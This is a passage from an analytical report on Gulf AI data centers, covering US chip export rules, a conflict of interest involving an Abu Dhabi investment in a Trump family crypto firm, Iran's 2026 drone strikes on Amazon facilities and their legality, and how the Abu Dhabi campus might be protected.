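For surveillance, the July rule matters more than the size of the campus, because face recognition and automated reading of messages for a population of about 11 million take far less than 5 GW. Emirati security agencies can now get advanced chips without a license, and they are eligible for easier access to some goods that the United States restricts for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment. American cloud companies can refuse customers who violate their terms of use,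 but they have little say over what a ministry does with its own servers.

The campus also depends on migrant workers. Around nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, including nearly all construction workers. Their right to stay is tied to a job, and the law bans strikes and does not provide for independent unions. Work on the site has continued through two summers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both ban outdoor work in the early afternoon during the hottest months and monitor wage payments electronically. Human Rights Watch has criticized the fixed midday hours because dangerous heat often lasts much longer. The July rule attaches no labor conditions to the chips. American companies could set their own labor conditions in their contracts with Khazna and publish accident and wage records for the site.

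### When the rulers own the company

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan has a role in developing Abu Dhabi's data centers, regulating them and overseeing their chips, jobs that different people hold in the United States. He controls G42, chairs MGX and manages the country's largest wealth fund. As national security adviser, he is responsible for preventing the diversion of chips. He also chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy, and in that role he welcomed the campus agreement in May 2025.

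This arrangement explains much of the speed, but it also means that if G42 broke the security terms, the Emirati official responsible for detecting the breach would also have the most to lose.

In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the ruling families decide on these projects and choose what to disclose. Outside researchers learn some of the rest from satellite images. Residents have no hearing where they can object, and the national assemblies only advise their governments. The money comes from state funds built on oil revenue, so citizens bear any losses without having voted on the investment. Nobody independent of the rulers checks the results unless a foreign government, lender or stock exchange requires it.

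Foreign investors may bring more disclosure than any domestic reform. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that listing Humain's shares would bring "audited disclosure" as well as capital. A New York listing would require Humain to report its debts and main risks, as Oracle does. Investors would learn little about working conditions or who uses the computers, and a listing would still be years away.

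The American side of the arrangement has become less open too. BIS issued the July rule without a public comment period, using the exemption in the 2018 export control law. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days whether to add a buyer to the list, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The list is public, an improvement on secret licenses. But BIS expects about 50 fewer license applications a year, which would leave fewer records for a congressional committee to request and release, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did for China.

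### The Trump family's cryptocurrency company

On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. The Trump and Witkoff families had founded the cryptocurrency company the year before. Steve Witkoff became Trump's envoy to the Middle East. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later, based on company documents, and a World Liberty spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2026).

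Eric Trump, the president's son, signed the agreement. The buyers paid half the price up front, and $187 million of that went to Trump family entities, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*. KION, a California broadcaster, citing the Journal, reported that at least $31 million went to Witkoff family entities. G42 executives received seats on World Liberty's board.

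MGX also did business with World Liberty, using the company's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives in safe assets such as government bonds and usually keeps the interest. At an assumed interest rate of 4 percent, $2 billion in tokens would earn the issuer $80 million a year for as long as they stayed in circulation.

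| Date | Emirati dealings with World Liberty | US decisions on Emirati chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tahnoun-backed vehicle agrees to buy 49 percent | |
| May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use USD1 for its Binance investment | Trump unveils the campus |
| November 2025 | | Commerce approves up to 35,000 chips for G42 |
| July 2026 | | G42 gets license-free chips, and BIS promises MGX a favorable review |

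Trump said he had not known about the investment. "My sons are handling that, my family is handling it," he told reporters. World Liberty's spokesperson, David Wachsman, said neither Trump nor Witkoff had any role in the sale or had been involved in the company since taking office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Wachsman called it ridiculous to hold a private American company to a special standard when it raises money.

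Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July rule part of a "corrupt deal" and asked for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to testify about it. She calculated from Trump's financial disclosure that he had made $263 million in connection with the sale. On the day the rule took effect, she and other Senate Democrats called for hearings into whether the Emirati money had influenced decisions on chips and weapons. Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, had asked World Liberty for its records in February. As members of the minority party, they could not compel testimony or the release of records.

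No public evidence shows that the payments secured the chips. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, notes that the rule itself contains no such evidence. The decisions also have other possible explanations. The UAE had been a close military partner for years and supported the United States in the war, and the administration wanted to sell more chips to friendly countries everywhere. Humain got the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025 without buying a share of World Liberty. That comparison is imperfect, because the PIF had invested $2 billion in the private equity firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law.

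But a conflict of interest exists even if nobody acted on it. A foreign official's investment vehicle paid the president's family while the official was seeking a decision from the president's government, and the public learned of it only after the US government had announced the campus and approved the first chips. The federal law that bars officials from deciding matters in which they have a financial interest does not apply to the president. The Constitution forbids a president to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that covers a family company's business deals. In 2021, it dismissed two such cases from Trump's first term because he had left office.

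The Commerce Department's files on G42 and MGX could show who proposed the favorable terms and what the other departments advised. The House Foreign Affairs Committee could vote to release the license records in those files.

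## Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A drone strike near a third Amazon data center, in Bahrain, damaged it too. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the strikes as the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centers. The strikes disrupted banking and payments, and Amazon permanently lost some of its customers' data. Iran later threatened Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the UAE–US AI Campus, and the Emirati government is reconsidering whether to build the rest of the campus in one place.

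### The strikes and the lost data

Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit one of its UAE sites, "creating sparks and fire", 404 Media reported. The company gave the time as 4:30 a.m. Pacific, or 4:30 p.m. in the UAE, but several later accounts place the attack before dawn. A day and a half later, Amazon blamed drones. In a status post quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026), it said drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that the strike in Bahrain was "in close proximity" to a third. Fortune (2026) reported that the buildings suffered structural damage, lost power and in some cases took in water from the firefighting.

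Cloud companies guard against fires and power failures by dividing each region into availability zones, separate data centers that back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans failed because Amazon lost two of its three UAE zones at once. A customer with copies in two of the three zones, chosen at random, had a one-in-three chance of having both copies in the damaged zones. Customers were responsible for making their own copies outside the region.

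On April 30, during a ceasefire, Amazon's status page still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that the company had stopped billing customers in both countries.

On September 15, six and a half months after the strikes, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The Bahrain region had gone offline in April, when a second zone failed. Most customers had already moved elsewhere or restored backups. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

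These losses weaken one argument for "sovereign" compute. Governments often want data at home so that no foreign power can cut them off, but during the war Amazon advised moving it abroad. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, points to Estonia's "data embassy" as an alternative. Estonia keeps backups of vital state records in Luxembourg, on servers under its own legal control.

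### Later attacks and threats

Both sides attacked data centers in the following weeks, though the later strikes are less well documented.

- On March 5, US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, according to Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites reports that one had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the force that claimed the attacks on Amazon.
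- On March 11, a missile hit a Tehran data center of the state-run Bank Sepah. US or Israeli forces apparently fired it, according to a press report cited in Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*.
- The same day, Iran's Tasnim news agency listed dozens of sites, including data centers of Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", The Intercept (2026) reported.
- Later in March, drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.
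- On March 31, Iranian state media threatened at least a dozen American companies. A drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day, and on April 2 state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai.
- In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. They had not carried out that threat when Clancy and Naugle wrote about it in June.

Iran's threats continued in October, when its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned of attacks on cables, data centers and AI facilities across the region, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026). *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), by Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, tied the warning to further US attacks.

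### Whether Iran aimed at Bahrain

Amazon, Iran and outside analysts give different accounts of the first day. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the fullest legal analysis, leaves open whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

| Source | UAE sites, March 1 | Bahrain site, March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | two direct hits | damage from a drone strike nearby |
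| Iran | Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack | deliberate target, according to the Fars news agency |
| RUSI | "highly likely" deliberate | debris from a nearby strike |
| Just Security | struck by Shahed 136 drones | near miss or collateral damage |
| UNIDIR | target | target |

The UAE strikes were probably deliberate. Iran's drones can easily hit something as big as a data center, and two hits on one company's buildings in a day would be an unlikely coincidence. For Bahrain, Amazon's account is more convincing than Iran's. Fars has ties to the Revolutionary Guard and a motive to present accidental damage as a success. It also said Iran had targeted Microsoft, according to OODA Loop's *Iran hits Amazon data centres in jolt to Gulf AI drive*, but The Intercept found later in March that only Amazon's centers were known to have come under fire.

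The April damage in Bahrain is harder to dismiss as an accident because it followed weeks of public threats. But Amazon did not immediately say whether drones had hit its buildings or landed nearby, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

### When a data center is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines both terms. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but Just Security explains that the same rules bind them as customary law. A commander must satisfy four requirements before attacking a data center.

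1. The site makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. For a commercial data center, this mostly depends on what runs there now or will run there. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough. Processing military intelligence would count, while storing the personnel files of park rangers would not.
2. Destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. If the armed forces have copies elsewhere, the advantage is smaller but does not disappear.
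3. The commander has done everything feasible to verify the first two points before the attack. If doubt remains, the site counts as civilian.
4. The expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the advantage, and no feasible alternative would do less harm. A cyberattack on the military's servers might be such an alternative.

Iran's own explanation does not meet the third requirement. Its state television said the Revolutionary Guard attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. An attacker who still needs to identify that role does not yet know that the target is military. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) stresses that an attacker must not strike first and establish a facility's military role later.

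The law is less settled for a building with both military and civilian users. If one of ten server halls handled military intelligence and the other nine served hospitals and banks, the United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective. They would not count damage to the nine civilian halls as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross would. If American forces had been using the Amazon sites, the American view would have made Iran's attack easier to justify.

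Under either view, the attacker has to consider foreseeable deaths and injuries, such as those that follow when a hospital loses a critical service, but not the failure of a banking app alone. Lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object" whose loss the attacker must also consider. The dispute matters more now that Amazon has declared some data unrecoverable.

Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's strikes were likely war crimes. Just Security finds that the strikes were unlawful if armed forces were not using the sites and had no firm plans to, but that the public evidence allows no definitive judgment if they were. That evidence points toward a violation, mainly because of Iran's statement.

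The same rules apply to the strikes in Tehran, but Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge their legality. A data center that ran the Revolutionary Guard's operations could be a lawful target. Bank Sepah has historic ties to Iran's army, but a bank that holds soldiers' accounts contributes much less to military action than one of the army's command systems does.

### What is known about American military use

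The US military relies heavily on commercial clouds. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites news reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran.

None of this shows that the buildings Iran hit did military work. Pentagon rules require cloud contractors to keep the department's data in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorizes an exception. Just Security found no sign of an exception for the Gulf. It thinks that if American forces did use the sites, they probably ran AI there to get faster answers rather than stored data. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and UNIDIR found no public information that confirms or refutes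 it. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did military work.

Ordinary customers could not have known either, because cloud companies don't publish who their customers are or where each one's work runs. A hospital, for example, may share a building with a military intelligence system without being told.

Governments also have a legal duty to protect civilians from this risk as far as feasible. Moffet and Travers want them to keep military and civilian data centers physically apart, for the same reason that they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. South Korea has a separate defense data center, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Separation costs money and can mean doing without the newest chips. Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces capabilities that state-owned data centers lack.

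### Whether strategic framing made data centers targets

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames American policy. According to this article, from a think tank that favors military restraint, Washington turned investment in Gulf data centers into a "loyalty test" and then made the centers useful to its own military. Clancy and Naugle argue more generally that data centers become strategic targets once AI becomes an instrument of national power.

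But Iran could have attacked Amazon's data centers for reasons unrelated to AI. It also hit airports and hotels, and Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes attacks on refineries and oil exports as part of a strategy of inflicting economic pain. Georgia Tech's article suggests that the data centers may have been targets of opportunity, since they are large and fragile and have no air defenses of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and only about four struck data centers.

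The choice of sites also fits the economic explanation better. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Both predate the Gulf's AI deals with President Trump, and they served banks and delivery apps. Iran threatened Stargate UAE, which the US and UAE governments had promoted as strategic, but did not hit it. This is only moderate evidence, because Stargate UAE was still under construction and had no chips.

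Data centers were therefore already worth attacking, and describing compute as a strategic resource made American ones more attractive targets. RUSI notes that Iran could have damaged the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest by hitting a Chinese company's data center, but that striking an American technology company also hurts the US stock market. Official talk of national power also gave Iran a ready justification. That justification has no legal force, because talk of AI dominance doesn't change whether a data center runs military software. Such talk becomes more dangerous if it persuades governments to move military work into commercial data centers.

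Gulf rulers hoped that American data centers would bring American protection. The data centers may still do that, but they also gave Iran more targets.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicted attacks on data centers, though for a different reason. They argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project to keep the rival from gaining overwhelming power, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. They expected the fear of sabotage to restrain all sides, and called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also recommended building data centers far from cities.

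The war supports the premise that cheap weapons can disable expensive data centers. A Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 by common estimates, while each of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi will cost about $3.8 billion, including chips. Destroying some of the cooling units can take a site offline, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, so a drone doesn't have to reach the chips.

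The war provides little evidence about whether the fear of sabotage restrains anyone. Iran was already under attack, and nothing suggests that it was trying to stop a project to build superintelligence. Its threat to Stargate UAE did not stop G42 from finishing the first two buildings. The United States and China would also take a much greater risk by bombing each other, because both have nuclear weapons.

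An attack on a large training cluster would probably set a developer back more than an attack on an ordinary cloud site, since training is harder to move. But developers keep copies of their models in several places, so bombing one data center would delay a project without erasing it. Moffet and Travers describe the bombing of the Tehran data centers as a response to Iran's strikes. If so, each side's attack invited another, which is the opposite of what the theory requires.

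### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the first attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people. The first gigawatt is to go ahead at the original site, with some added protection. The other four will probably be spread across the country. Officials are also considering several ways to protect the buildings:

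- underground data centers, with the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains
- interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam them
- blast-resistant concrete
- extra backup power and cooling.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review" for security. This statement is consistent with the story, because the first phase can stay on schedule while officials revise the plans for the rest.

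Dispersing the campus would limit the damage from any single strike, but the whole country is within range of Iran's drones, and Amazon lost two separate UAE zones in one attack. More sites would also need more grid connections and air defenses, and operators would have trouble training one model across them. Building underground would protect the chips, but some cooling equipment would remain exposed at the surface to release their heat.

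Storing military data in halls inside mountains has a legal advantage if only the armed forces use those halls. Enemies could lawfully attack the halls, but they would have less justification for attacking commercial data centers. If banks and ministries also used the halls, the UAE would create the same mix of military and civilian use that Iran alleged at Amazon's data centers.

Reuters could not determine how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $37.9 billion per gigawatt. Computing equipment usually accounts for 80 percent of that, which leaves about $7.6 billion for the buildings, power and cooling. As a rough estimate, protection that raised this part by half would add $3.8 billion per gigawatt, or about $15 billion for the four gigawatts that officials are reconsidering. Building halls inside mountains could cost much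 more.

### Secrecy and disclosure

The Iranian video from April included a map of the Stargate UAE site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location had not been publicly known, and two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was correct. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

Construction workers and nearby residents had the most to gain from knowing. A missile meant for the base could fall on the campus, even if Iran never aims at it.

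Some information about data centers is still worth keeping secret. Epoch AI used satellite images and permit documents to measure Stargate's progress in Texas, and an attacker could use the same sources to locate the cooling units. A sensible rule would separate information that an enemy can easily get anyway from information that would make an attack more effective.

| Information | Value to an attacker | Value to the public | Reasonable treatment |
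|---|---|---|---|
| Location and size | low, since satellites show both | high for workers and neighbors | publish |
| Total power, water, cost and subsidies | low | high | publish |
| Whether armed forces use the site | high | high for civilian customers | keep military work separate; tell an independent reviewer |
| Layout of backup power, cooling controls and air defenses | high | low | keep secret; let an independent reviewer inspect |

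A legislative committee or an auditor with security clearance could review the data centers' protection. In the United States, the committees that oversee the military could do this. The UAE has no comparable independent body. Foreign lenders, or American companies with their own staff on site, could inspect some of the protection, but they would answer to their shareholders.

A more basic problem, according to RUSI, is that most governments don't know which data centers their critical services depend on. Regulators could require hospitals, banks and utilities to report this confidentially and to keep a copy of essential data in another country. These measures would have prevented much of the harm in Bahrain without giving Iran any information.

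### Who pays for protection

Data center operators normally pay for fences and security cameras, but governments usually provide missile defense. RUSI leaves open whether governments should require physical protection for data centers that foreign companies own, and what those companies would owe in return.

Air defense is expensive and scarce. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so shooting down 100 Shaheds with Patriots would cost about $400 million, while the drones would cost at most $5 million. Guns, jammers and cheaper interceptors narrow that gap. But a battery that guards a data center can't also guard a desalination plant, so someone has to decide which to protect first. If public forces protect a commercial campus, its owners could reasonably pay a fee, as airlines pay for airport security.

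Ordinary commercial property policies exclude war damage. Owners can buy separate war cover, but insurers raise its price or withdraw it when a war begins. After the March attacks, Amazon had to replace its own equipment and gave up revenue, while customers without backups lost their data.

Governments have insured against war before when private insurers would not. In 1914 Congress set up a federal bureau to cover American ships and cargo. A similar scheme for data centers could keep construction going in the Gulf, but taxpayers would bear losses at sites that private companies chose. A government that offered it could at least charge higher premiums for a campus beside an air base and require owners to keep military work out of civilian buildings.
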